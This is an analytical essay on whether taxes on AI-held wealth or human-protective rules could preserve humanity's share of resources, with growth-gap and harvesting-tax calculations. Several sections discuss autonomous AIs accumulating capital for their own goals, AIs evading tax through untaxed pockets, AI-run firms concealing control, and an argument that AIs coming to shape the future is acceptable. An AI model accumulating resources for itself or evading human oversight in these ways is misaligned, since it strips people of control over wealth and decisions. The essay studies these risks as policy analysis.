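# Taxation and regulatory capture as ways for humans to keep their share of resources from AI systems

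## The question and what it assumes

Taxation and regulatory capture could help people keep a share of the world's resources if artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most productive work. Governments would tax what AI systems earn or own and pass the money on to people. Regulatory capture would mean people writing rules that favour humans over machines, for example by reserving certain jobs or kinds of property for themselves. Some heads of AI companies already argue for such taxes. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, urged billionaires to support higher taxes on AI wealth and warned that they would otherwise get a version "designed by a mob", according to *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (Axios, 2026).

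In a hypothetical country, AI runs the farms, the power stations, the factories and most of the hospitals. Some of the companies involved have human shareholders. Others are controlled by an autonomous AI, meaning an AI system that holds or directs assets in pursuit of its own goals, whatever its legal status. Almost no employer needs humans. A former teacher lives on a monthly payment, which the government funds by taxing the companies and the autonomous AIs. Her neighbour works as a notary, because the law still requires notaries to be human, and rents out a field of a kind that only humans may own. His job and his field depend on protective rules, which reserve work, property or decisions for humans. Both neighbours live well. The question is whether the payment, the job and the field will last through fifty or five hundred years of growth, and what share of the country's wealth they will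 then make up.

### The labour share and why it could fall

Most people today get their share of what the economy produces through wages. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell defines capital as everything productive besides labour, such as a barber's chair and scissors or the equipment in a factory.

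The American labour share stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). In the 1930s the economist John Maynard Keynes had already called its stability "a bit of a miracle", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why are workers feeling so stressed?* (2026). It has since dropped, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 53.0% of the output of American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. AI probably explains little of this. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, blamed technological change in general, market concentration and workers' weaker bargaining position, and saw little displacement of workers by AI so far, according to ANI's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*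 (2026). The case for a labour share near zero therefore has to come from theory.

Trammell's argument starts with the example of a worker with two hands, who has little use for a third hammer. As hammers accumulate, each one earns its owner less, while the workers who can use them earn more. Labour and capital are then complements. Economists also apply a stricter test based on shares of income. If capital grows faster than the workforce and its share of total income falls, the two are "gross complements"; if its share rises, they are "gross substitutes". Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found that, at least in the United States, capital does not easily replace labour. He argues that this is why saving by the rich did not, by itself, widen inequality without limit. As they invested more, their returns fell and everyone's wages rose.

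Once robots can use tools themselves, extra machines no longer need extra workers to run them, and Trammell expects the share of income that goes to the machines' owners to rise towards 100%. But he also says that if some essential job remains that only people can do, demand for those people will soar as everything else gets cheap, and the labour share could even go up.

The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works this out in a model. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which output cannot keep growing (producing energy, feeding people, advancing science), from supplementary work, whose absence would disappoint people and stop nothing (crafts, hospitality, perhaps academic economics). He assumes that AI can do every kind of work at some finite cost in computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. It follows that machines eventually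 take on all the bottleneck work. Write *Q* for the economy's total computing power and *H* for the computing power it would take to replicate everything that human workers do. Labour's share of output can then be no larger than

*H* / (*Q* + *H*).

If the population is steady, *H* stays constant while *Q* keeps growing, so the fraction goes to zero. Restrepo puts a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and the combined peak of all today's computers at about 10^21, so *H* is much larger for now. He cites a long-run estimate for *Q* of 10^54. Eight billion brains at 10^18 operations a second each would be less than one part in 10^26 of that.

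Restrepo argues that comparative advantage would not rescue workers. David Ricardo's principle is that two countries gain from trade even when one is better at everything, which suggests that humans could specialise in some essential task and sell it to the machines. Restrepo thinks the supply of human work on that task would stay fixed while everything else multiplied, until it became worthwhile to use computing power for it too. His premise that machines can do every essential task is easier to attack than his logic. People may simply want some services from other people, and Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, concede that such demand could survive extremely capable machines. Restrepo replies that enough computing power would make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better doctor because it was a machine. His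 reply is plausible for doctors but less so for priests or judges. A legislature could also make the premise false by reserving an essential task for humans, who would then be a bottleneck again even though machines could do the work.

### Share and level

Even with a labour share of zero, people in Restrepo's model still earn wages, because each hour of their work saves computing power that has other uses. On average those wages are higher than before advanced AI, but they no longer rise with the economy.

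Total human income can rise while the human share falls. "The human share" can mean either the fraction of total output that people receive or the fraction of total wealth that they own. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people receive 60. Later it produces 10,000 units and they receive 500. Their share of output has fallen from 60% to 5%, but their income is more than eight times as high. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this with the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, which lost its dominance as a class while many of its members invested in industry and prospered.

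People who argue about taxing AI often confuse three outcomes. In the first, the human share of resources stays constant. In the second, people hold a smaller share of a much larger total. The third is loss of control, in which people can no longer decide or enforce what they receive. Even a generous allowance counts as loss of control if its recipients cannot defend it.

People might mind having a smaller share even if it made everyone richer, partly because machines cannot multiply everything. The arithmetic of the 500 units holds only for goods that factories can keep making. Trammell imagines quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. Beaches are a luxury, but people need land and energy. If human incomes rise tenfold while AI-held incomes rise a thousandfold, and both sides bid for the same land and power, people will end up with more manufactured goods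 but less land. This may be a distant worry, since Trammell puts natural resources' share of world income at only about 5% today, but he adds that it would presumably rise to 100% in a world full of solar panels and robot factories.

Bargaining power is another reason. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) describe a common worry that democracy and the welfare state developed partly because industry needed literate, urban workers who could organise and strike, and that both may decline once those workers aren't needed. The theory of gradual disempowerment builds on this. Trammell and Ho find the worry too fatalistic as it stands, because rich countries already support the old, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour has little market value. But most voters in those countries work, have worked or expect to grow old, and a world without work would test that support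 much more severely.

In the long run, whoever holds most of the wealth decides what most of it is used for. Many writers on AI risk treat the loss of that influence as a catastrophe in itself. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* disputes this, arguing that if advanced AIs have rich preferences of their own, there is nothing wrong with them coming to shape the future, provided the change is peaceful and people are not left poor. Readers who accept that argument will be content with a smaller human share, while those who reject it will want a constant share, which is much harder to secure through taxation.

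### Who owns the AI

So far "people" and "AI" have stood on opposite sides of the ledger. Whether they belong there depends on who owns the machines.

Suppose first that people own all AI systems, and that this ownership is widely spread. The human share of wealth is then 100% even if labour's share of income is zero, and a tax on AI only moves money from some people to others. Wealth today is less evenly spread than this suggests. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell gives 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. But Americans don't all own the same mix. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in housing, which gains little from automation, and 42%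 of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

Another possibility is that a few humans own the AI companies. Barr warned at Yale in November 2026 that if a handful of firms dominate, "the wealth of the managers and owners of these firms will surge". The Federal Reserve survey he cited found that the richest tenth of American households already held nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half held 2%. In this case humans as a species still hold 100% of the resources, but that figure doesn't show whether the former teacher gets her payment. Her problem is an old one, because a wealthy minority would rather not pay, and its members can vote, hire lawyers and give to campaigns.

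The human share of wealth itself falls only when autonomous AIs hold wealth. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as the second of two stages. In the first, labour becomes less important but people still consume what the economy makes. In the second, AI systems produce most of the value and also use a growing part of it for purposes other than human consumption. The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, thinks AI ownership of wealth is the more pressing case, and asks Trammell why one should presume that humans keep most of the capital.

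A commenter under *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* doubts that many AIs could become rich, because few people would give much money away to an AI and AIs that worked for pay would earn only enough to subsist, whereas humans start out with everything. The author suggests another route. An AI that manages a billionaire's affairs might carry on after his death, still pursuing what it took to be his wishes, without anyone having given it the money. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe something similar for companies, which AI systems might run by themselves, reinvesting nearly all the surplus and showing little profit to tax. The shareholders could all still be human, so a register of owners would not show the shift in control. The definition of an autonomous AI therefore has to cover assets that it directs as well as assets that it holds.

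### Humans as the incumbents

Regulatory capture usually refers to an interest group, typically an industry, bending public rules to its own benefit, not to humanity as a whole doing so. The idea goes back to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, who held that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under and have it run in their favour, although the article never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An essay in ProMarket (2021) traces his mechanism to Mancur Olson's work on collective action. Producers are few, informed and organised, and can pay for lobbyists and campaigns, while consumers are many and mostly unaware of what a rule costs them, so politicians favour the producers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly,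 the companies know more than their regulators, and a few hold most of the money.

The same article quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". Under this definition, the special interest could be the human species. Humans would then be the incumbents, protecting themselves from a more productive newcomer much as licensed taxi drivers did from ride-hailing apps.

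The analogy with Stigler's account of regulatory capture is weak in two ways. His winners are compact groups, and humanity is far from compact. In his account, people at large are the consumers who lose, and the AI companies are the producers. People do have a monopoly on votes and seats in parliament, and human-friendly rules would have to rest on that. The word "capture" also implies that a rule departs from the public interest. If the public consists of humans, a rule that benefits all of them serves that interest, and calling it capture makes sense only to someone who also counts the interests of AIs or the output that the rule forgoes. A single profession fits the classic account much better, since notaries gain from a law that requires their services while others, such as a former teacher living on an allowance, pay their fees.

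### What "indefinitely" demands

An arrangement meant to last indefinitely must survive much more than a tax that only needs to raise enough money for thirty years. It must survive an economy that may grow thousands of times larger, rival states that offer AI companies better terms, governments that come to power promising repeal, and AI systems far more capable than any its drafters had in mind. Trammell and Ho remark that no law of nature rules out permanent transfers to people who produce nothing. That is true but only weakly reassuring, because an arrangement can be possible in every year and still be unlikely to last a thousand years.

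The podcaster Dwarkesh argues in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that AIs trading under human law would outcompete any that left to build on their own, as long as the constraints "aren't too onerous". But keeping the human share constant may require onerous taxes, heavy enough to markedly cut AI growth and not merely raise revenue.

For either method to preserve the human share for good, then, all of the following would have to hold.

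1. The tax or rule offsets the growth gap, the amount by which AI-held wealth outgrows human-held wealth each year.
2. Governments can find something to tax that they can measure and that its owners cannot easily disguise or move.
3. Enough states keep to similar terms that investment does not drain away to the cheapest.
4. Protective rules leave humans with real income and real decisions, and not only with titles.
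5. People keep the power to enforce all this when nobody needs their labour.
6. AI systems that hold or direct wealth go on complying, because they cannot refuse or because refusing would cost them more.

Someone who would accept a smaller share of a much larger total can drop the first condition. If people both own and direct the AI, the human owners' willingness to pay replaces the sixth condition.

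## How a share shrinks and what tax would hold it steady

Simple arithmetic gives the size of the tax that would offset the growth gap. The result is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody has measured such a gap between people and autonomous AIs, and a real one would not stay constant for decades.

Let people own a fraction *s* of all wealth and autonomous AIs own the rest. Let *d* be the growth gap, in percentage points a year. Over *t* years the ratio of human to AI wealth then shrinks by the factor

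e^(−*dt*).

Suppose people start with half of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while AI-held wealth grows by 15%. The human share falls to 27% after ten years, 12% after twenty and about 0.7% after fifty. Over those fifty years human wealth grows about twelvefold. Growth rates of 1% and 11% would shrink the share just as fast, because the gap is still 10 points, but would leave people with much less wealth.

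### The rate that holds a share constant

Now suppose that governments tax AI-held wealth at a yearly rate *τ* and give the money to people, who invest it. AI-held wealth grows *τ* points more slowly. Human-held wealth grows faster by *τ*(1 − *s*)/*s*, because the money leaves a fortune of size 1 − *s* and joins one of size *s*. The share stays constant if the two effects together close the gap:

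*τ* + *τ*(1 − *s*)/*s* = *d*, which simplifies to *τ* = *s* × *d*.

If AI-held wealth grows by 15% a year and human-held wealth by 5%, a tax that holds the human share at 50% must take 5% of AI-held wealth every year and give it to people. Both then grow by 10%. To hold the share at 90%, the tax must take 9%. AI-held wealth is then only a ninth of human-held wealth, so the proceeds add just one point to human growth, and the other nine points have to come from slowing the growth of AI-held wealth. Both rates are onerous, since the 5% tax takes a third of that growth and the 9% tax takes three-fifths.

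The gap could also be much larger. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published an interview with a physicist who estimates that an economy of self-replicating machines could roughly double every year, even under heavy regulation. If AIs owned most of such an economy while people kept their savings in ordinary houses, a gap of 50 percentage points would be unsurprising. Keeping a half share for humans would then require an annual tax of 25% on AI-held wealth.

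The rule assumes that people invest what they receive. If they spend it, the payments add nothing to human-held wealth, and the tax alone has to close the gap, which takes a rate of 10% instead of 5%. A steady "harvesting tax" on AI-owned capital can still give people a constant fraction of AI wealth to live on each year, even as their share of wealth shrinks. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds a related condition for income. In its model of full automation, a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everybody) keeps pace in the long run only if governments tie it to total capital income. The owners of capital would have a strong incentive to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly.

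The same formula can be rearranged to give the human share that a fixed tax can support, which is *τ*/*d*. With a tax of 1% and a gap of 10 points, the human share moves toward 10%, whether it starts above or below that level. People who began with half of all wealth would still have about 11% after fifty years, compared with 0.7% without the tax. A light tax can therefore preserve some of the human share, as long as it reaches all AI-held wealth. But if the gap widened to 50 points, the same 1% would support a share of only 2%, so if a legislature set the rate once and never changed it, the share it could support would fall whenever faster growth widened the gap.

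### What an untaxed pocket does

Suppose AI-held wealth worth one thousandth of the total escapes the tax, perhaps because one AI reports nothing or one country declines to collect. That wealth grows at the full untaxed rate, while all other wealth, human and AI alike, grows more slowly by *s* × *d*. The untaxed wealth reaches half of the total once it has grown 999-fold relative to the rest, which takes ln(999)/(*s* × *d*) years. With *s* at 50%, that is about 138 years if *d* is 10 points and about 28 years if *d* is 50 points. At that date people still own half of the taxed wealth, which is only a quarter of all wealth.

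| Human share to hold | Growth gap | Share after 50 years with no tax | Yearly tax needed | Years until a 0.1% pocket holds half of all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 27% | 1% | 691 |
| 50% | 10 points | 0.7% | 5% | 138 |
| 50% | 50 points | practically zero | 25% | 28 |
| 90% | 10 points | 5.7% | 9% | 77 |
| 90% | 50 points | practically zero | 45% | 15 |

Better enforcement adds surprisingly little time before the untaxed pocket catches up. Shrinking the pocket tenfold, to one part in ten thousand, delays that date by 46 years in the 10-point case and by nine in the 50-point case. Raising the tax on everyone else to make up for the loss only increases the pocket's advantage. Defending a larger share requires a higher tax, so the pocket catches up sooner.

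The calculation assumes that hidden wealth earns as much as open wealth, and that governments take no action as the pocket grows. In the 10-point case, the pocket would hold a tenth of the world's wealth after about 94 years. By then nobody could overlook it, though it might still be hard to seize. A hidden AI will also probably earn less, because it cannot sign enforceable contracts, borrow from banks or sell to law-abiding customers. If the loss exceeds *s* × *d* a year, the pocket shrinks relative to the rest. Governments would therefore need to make evading the tax cost more than paying it, but would not have to find every pocket. That is a reasonable goal at 5 points a year and a much harder one at 25. The claim that AIs trading under human law would outcompete any that left also requires evasion to cost more than the tax.

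### Why AI-held wealth might grow faster

If the gap were zero, the human share would stay constant without any tax. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that autonomous AIs would increase their share even in a peaceful, law-abiding economy where people initially owned everything.

When a new kind of economy appears, he argues, most of the growth comes from new firms, and owners of existing assets cannot tell in advance which ones. Owners could buy index funds, which hold shares in every company on some list, but such lists cover firms that are already large, and a young firm with low costs can grow on its own profits without ever selling shares to outsiders. Owners could also charge the new firms for the use of capital, but to capture all of the gain they would have to know how much each borrower could pay. They don't know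 this, much as landowners who knew the yield of a field could not guess the profits of a factory built on it. Some value therefore goes to whoever runs the new business. If AIs run it, they build up capital of their own.

Even a small loss compounds. If the original owners keep 99% of the value in each round of growth, newcomers start the next round with 1%, and the loss repeats. After 69 rounds, the original owners have lost half their share. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably keep less than 50%, and at that rate seven rounds would leave them with under 1%. Faster growth shortens each round, so the share shrinks sooner.

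Unlike a growth gap, leakage moves wealth from people to AIs even if both earn the same return, and offsetting it takes a different tax. If 1% of human-held wealth leaked to AIs every year and there were no growth gap, a 1% tax on AI-held wealth would hold the human share at 50%. Holding it at 90% would take a 9% tax, and holding it at 99% would take nearly all AI-held wealth each year, so taxing AIs alone could hardly preserve a share that high. The required rate rises with the human share because there is more human wealth to leak and less AI wealth to tax.

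The argument depends on the newcomers being AIs that keep what they gain. The human share doesn't change when value leaks from a human investor to a human founder, or when an AI passes its earnings on to its human owner. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build AIs with independent goals. He expects them to arise from mistakes, hostile people or a slow extension of autonomy, and he proposes preventing AIs that can replicate, trade and support themselves. He also expects most people to live better than they do now while their share shrinks.

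A gap can open without any leakage if some owners save more than others. Suppose everyone earns 20% a year on capital, but one owner reinvests all of it while another spends half. The first fortune grows by 20% and the second by 10%, which is the 10-point gap in the example above. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that full automation removes the old correction, in which savers' investments raised everyone else's wages. Nearly everything would eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most, bind their heirs to do the same and take the right amount of risk. The last condition comes from the Kelly rule, an investment formula that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Timid investors' fortunes grow too slowly, and reckless investors eventually go bust.

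Great fortunes have seldom behaved this way so far, because their owners died and their heirs or foundations spent the money. An AI need not die, and according to the essay, AIs may find it much easier than people to commit to a fixed policy. In a comment under the essay, Jan Kulveit, lead author of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that AIs would end up with the capital, rather than the descendants of today's rich, and that the human share would fall to roughly zero. Like Millidge, he argued that new forms of capital appear, that investors cannot own a slice of all of them, and that AIs will know more about them than people do. By June 2026 Patel was applying the saving argument to AIs himself, in an interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. He said that firms or AIs that prefer growing to consuming will come to hold more of the economy,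 and that a few of them are enough. Imas doubted that preferences usually work like this, since rich people tend to want admiration and end up buying things and building libraries. But he had no reply to the possibility that a few exceptions would be enough, and Trammell pointed out that some people already have such preferences.

The saving argument is arithmetically sound, and it doesn't require AIs to have superior skill or bad intentions. The size of the gap it produces is much less clear. Someone with a great fortune can live very well on 1% of it a year, and if most people were that rich and spent that little, the gap would be about one percentage point. Most people are nowhere near this. Trammell reports that about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth, so they have nothing to reinvest until somebody gives it to them. He also suggests a law requiring everyone to spend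 a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as American foundations must, which would directly restrain the most determined savers. All of this assumes that governments will respect property claims of any size forever, which thezvi identified as an unstated premise of the essay.

### Whether people can keep pace by investing

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson sees no reason for the human share to collapse. He argues that people will still own capital when their labour is worthless, and that superhuman AI can invest it for them. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to what an AI costs to run, because anyone with more computing power can make more copies. An AI would then spend all its pay on renting computers and save nothing. If wages stay higher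 than that, governments could tax them at more than half.

An owner might have reasons to pay an AI more than it costs to run. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers companies that AI agents run for human owners. An owner could take all the company's assets as dividends and wind it up. But if the company was doing well, he might rationally prefer to give the AIs a salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals.

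David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper Davidson was criticising, replied that the point about running costs would also imply that no company could ever grow, since competition would make its expenses equal to its revenue. But some companies earn more than their costs, invest the surplus and gain lasting advantages from size or from networks of customers, and some AIs would do the same. Davidson accepted that wages probably wouldn't be exactly at the limit, though he thought they might come close. Duvenaud's argument is stronger, because low average wages would keep most AIs poor, but the patient-saver argument requires only a few rich ones. Capital that AIs already hold also grows whatever their labour earns.

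On investing, Duvenaud objected that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy into OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers. That was true in early 2025 but is only partly true now. xAI became part of SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026). Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026, and anyone whose broker deals in American shares can now buy them, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) explains. Anthropic expected to reserve up to 20% of the offering for individuals, compared with the usual 5% to 10%, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO*. It named brokers in the United States and more than a dozen other countries but none in India, where investors had to wait for trading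 to begin, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO country-wise broker list across markets* notes. OpenAI remains private and now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

The objection still holds on timing. Anthropic was already worth about $1.5 trillion when the public could first buy in, and the offering covered only about 5% of the company, so individuals got at most about 1% of the company at the offer price. The earlier growth had gone to founders, employees and private investors. In Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026), a broker in private shares said he would rather own SpaceX from a valuation of $50 billion than wait for $1.75 trillion. Trammell estimates that private firms hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Small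 investors can therefore still buy into most of the market, but not necessarily the part that grows fastest.

Rules that keep ordinary people out of private companies keep most AIs out too, so they concentrate wealth among a few humans without reducing humanity's total share. Millidge's version of the problem is more worrying, because a firm that finances itself doesn't need to sell shares to anyone. The present AI boom doesn't fit this version well, since OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025 and companies that lose money on this scale have to sell part of themselves to outsiders. Later AI-run firms with cheap computing and steady profits might not need to.

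### If wages do not vanish

Part of the case for a tax rests on the prediction that wages will shrink to almost nothing as a share of income. The economist Brian Albrecht disputes this in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). The title refers to Thomas Piketty, who argued that wealth tends to concentrate without limit unless governments or disasters intervene. Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income may rise a great deal, but argues that it can approach 100% only if machines become perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital accumulates without end. Endless accumulation requires each new machine to earn more than the value it loses each year plus the return savers demand for waiting. He puts the loss for the latest AI hardware at perhaps 30%, mostly because better models make old ones obsolete, and the return at 3%. Capital would therefore always have to earn more than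 33% a year, however much of it already existed. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, and labour might keep 20% or 30% of income.

If people saved an amount equal to 1% of all wealth from their wages each year, the tax needed to hold a half share against a 10-point gap would fall from 5% to 4%.

The 33% hurdle is easier to meet than it looks. Hardware becomes obsolete because its replacement is better or cheaper. If a $100 machine loses 30% of its value because an equivalent one will cost $70 next year, the first must earn about $33 a year but the second only $23. Investment therefore gets easier over time unless the machines' work loses value as fast. Trammell said in the June interview that this has happened in the past, since one can describe Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, as the value of computation halving every 18 months. Patel answered that an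 H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier. That is only one product in a boom, but it is evidence against rapid obsolescence in the hardware Albrecht has in mind. Depreciation also affects human and AI owners alike, so it does not by itself narrow the gap between them.

*Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Trammell, 2026) describes another way wages could last. Machine-made goods could become so plentiful that one more doubling of them would be worth less than a concert ticket. People would then spend most of their money on services they want from other people, and the labour share could even rise towards 100%. Trammell still expects it to fall towards zero, because people have only so many hours to enjoy concerts, and because some machine-made goods, such as weapons and legal services, keep their value when what matters is having more than one's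 rivals.

Even if he is wrong about that, a high labour share might not protect the human share of wealth. Patel described a one-way flow in which people pay one another for human services and also buy goods from the machine economy, whose owners don't want a human barista. If those owners are autonomous AIs, the wages people pay one another stay among people, while the money they spend on machine-made goods goes to the AIs. Wages would help people keep up only if AIs also wanted to buy something from them. Imas saw no reason to think that a fully autonomous AI would prefer dealing with humans.

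Albrecht also objects that a tax on capital ends up falling on wages, even if every country imposes it. Savers who insist on a certain return after tax will save less until capital is scarce enough to push the return back up. Firms then have fewer machines, and workers earn less. This is a serious problem while most people still live by working. The objection is much weaker against a tax on autonomous AIs of the kind that opens the gap. Albrecht's savers avoid the tax by consuming their wealth instead of investing it, but an AI whose only goal is to accumulate wealth wouldn't do that. It would pay the tax and keep saving, unless it could move its capital to a country that taxed it less.

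## A steady tax on capital that AI owns

In Korinek and Lockwood's model of a harvesting tax, the taxpayer is an AI that pays its tax and keeps saving. They start from an economy in which a single AI owns all the capital, and ask how much of it governments should take each year for people to live on. They describe two ways such an economy could arise. A few people could come to own the whole AI industry and, already having everything they want, reinvest nearly all the returns. Or AI systems could accumulate resources for goals of their own.

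Economists usually advise taxing consumption rather than the ordinary return on capital, because taxing that return discourages saving. Korinek and Lockwood follow this advice when people own the capital, since people eventually spend their money. But they support taxing the capital of an AI that spends only on its own projects, because sales taxes would never apply to that spending.

### One year in the model

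Each year the economy produces output *AK*, where *K* is the capital stock and *A* is output per unit of capital. Output here includes the machines that survive the year. If *A* is 1.25, 100 units of capital become 125 by the end of the year.

The AI first spends part of the 125 on its own goals. The government cannot tax that spending, and people get nothing from it. The government then takes a fraction *τ* of what is left and gives it to people, who consume all of it. The rest becomes next year's capital.

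The AI's spending depends on its patience, *γ*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next year's spending relative to this year's. With a *γ* of 0.96, the AI spends 4% of output, or 5 units, leaving 120. A 4% tax on the remainder gives people 4.8 units and leaves 115.2 as capital, so the economy grows by 15.2%.

Korinek and Lockwood call *τ* a tax on capital income, but because output includes the surviving machines, it works like a yearly tax on wealth. Straub and Werning note in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (2020) that a model can use either tax, because both can produce the same return after tax. The 4.8 units are 4% of the stock but 19% of the year's gain of 25. The effective American tax rate is about 5% on software and equipment and 25.5% on labour, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). The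 harvesting tax would therefore be roughly four times as heavy as today's tax on machines and somewhat lighter than the tax on labour.

### Why the best rate is about 4%

The AI in the model values its spending by its logarithm, which means that doubling its spending is worth the same to it at any level. Suppose it spends a fraction *e* of this year's output. Whatever it saves scales up its spending in every later year, and those years together have the weight *γ* + *γ*² + … = *γ*/(1 − *γ*). The AI therefore picks the *e* that maximises

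ln *e* + [*γ*/(1 − *γ*)] × ln(1 − *e*),

and the answer is *e* = 1 − *γ*. The tax rate does not appear. A tax leaves the AI a fixed fraction of whatever it saves, and the logarithm turns that fraction into a constant, which lowers the AI's score by the same amount whether it saves a lot or a little. So the AI spends the share 1 − *γ* of output whatever the tax, and capital grows each year by the factor

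(1 − *τ*)*γA*.

People face the same kind of choice about the harvest. Let *β* be their discount factor, the weight they put on next year's consumption relative to this year's. Taking a larger fraction raises this year's consumption and lowers every later year's, so the best rate maximises

ln *τ* + [*β*/(1 − *β*)] × ln(1 − *τ*),

which gives *τ* = 1 − *β*. Korinek and Lockwood take the usual estimate that people discount the future by about 4% a year. With *β* at 0.96, later years together count 24 times as much as this one, and the best rate is one part in 25.

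This rate depends only on human impatience, not on how productive the capital is or how patient the AI is. People who care more about their descendants should therefore set a lower rate, which is an odd result for anyone who wants to preserve the human share. If *β* were 0.99, the best rate would be 1%, and people would receive under 1% of output every year forever in exchange for faster growth.

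The AI's patience still affects how much people get. A more patient AI spends less on itself and leaves more to tax, so the AI most likely to crowd everyone else out of ownership also yields the most tax revenue.

### The variant with a rate of 11%

The 4% result also relies on people valuing their own consumption by its logarithm. Economists describe this with the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how readily people postpone consumption when waiting pays better. The logarithm corresponds to a *σ* of 1. Korinek and Lockwood consider values below 1 more realistic, and for these the best rate is

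*τ* = 1 − *β*^*σ* × (*γA*)^(*σ* − 1).

With *σ* at 0.5, *β* at 0.96 and *γA* at 1.2, as in the worked year above, this comes to 10.6%, or about 11%. People who know they will be far richer in thirty years have less reason to save now, and if *σ* is low this matters more to them than the high return on saving.

Faster growth then raises the best tax rate. If capital could double every year (*γA* = 2), the best rate would be about 31%, whereas with logarithmic utility it would still be 4%. Whether the rate should be 4% or much higher therefore depends on a feature of human preferences that economists have measured only at growth rates of a few per cent.

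### A larger share of a smaller total

At any steady tax rate, people receive the fraction *τγ* of output forever while owning no wealth. At a rate of 4%, this is 3.8% of output. The earlier rule for keeping a share of wealth, that the tax equals the share times the growth gap, does not apply because people consume everything they receive.

Governments could set the rate higher than Korinek and Lockwood recommend. The table uses their figure of 1.2 for *γA*, with *γ* at 0.96, and starts from 100 units of capital.

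| Yearly tax | Human fraction of output | Human fraction of the year's gain | Growth of capital | Human income, first year | Human income, 50 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.8% | 19% | 15.2% | 4.8 | about 5,700 |
| 11% | 10.6% | 53% | 6.8% | 13.2 | about 350 |
| 17% | 16.3% | 82% | −0.4% | 20.4 | about 17 |
| 50% | 48% | 240% | −40% | 60 | practically zero |

At a tax rate of 16.7%, capital stops growing. People get 80% of each year's gain, the AI spends the other 20%, and both amounts stay the same forever. Above that rate, the capital shrinks. A 50% tax makes people rich for about three years and leaves less than 1% of the capital after ten.

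From the tenth year, people taxing at 4% have more to spend than people taxing at 17%, and from the fourteenth year they also have more than people taxing at 11%. On these figures, a 30-year-old would probably vote for 4% and an 80-year-old for a much higher rate.

Heavy taxation can therefore preserve a large human share of output in this model, but the economy then barely grows. Whether that is acceptable depends on how rich everyone already is. The Harvard economist Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, argues that in a world of abundance the loss of some investment is "at most a minor concern". He adds that taxing capital owners helps to make an economic system legitimate to the people who live under it, which may be worth more than the lost growth. His argument is a good reason to prefer a tax of 11% to one of 4%, but a weaker reason to choose 17%, because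 a country that stands still while others grow by 15% a year will not remain important for long.

### Saving part of the harvest

People own nothing in the model only because Korinek and Lockwood assume that people consume the whole harvest. If people can save some of it, the result changes completely.

Suppose governments tax the AI's capital at 4%, and people consume three-quarters of the proceeds and put the rest into a fund. The fund earns the same return as the AI's capital, pays no tax, and pays out 4% of its value each year. Before new deposits it grows by 20% a year, compared with 15.2% for the AI's capital, because only the AI pays the tax. After about 40 years the fund is as large as everything the AI owns. People at first consume less than they would without the fund, 3.6 units instead of 4.8, but they catch up by the seventeenth year. The people's fund gains on the AI's capital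 for the same reason that untaxed wealth held by AI could slowly outgrow a taxed economy.

The result depends heavily on the fund and the AI earning equal returns. If the fund earned 15% a year while the AI earned 25%, perhaps because the best new ventures never sold shares to outsiders, the fund would level off at a quarter of the AI's capital, and people would own a fifth of all wealth. That share is much less than half but still substantial, and it would last as long as the tax did.

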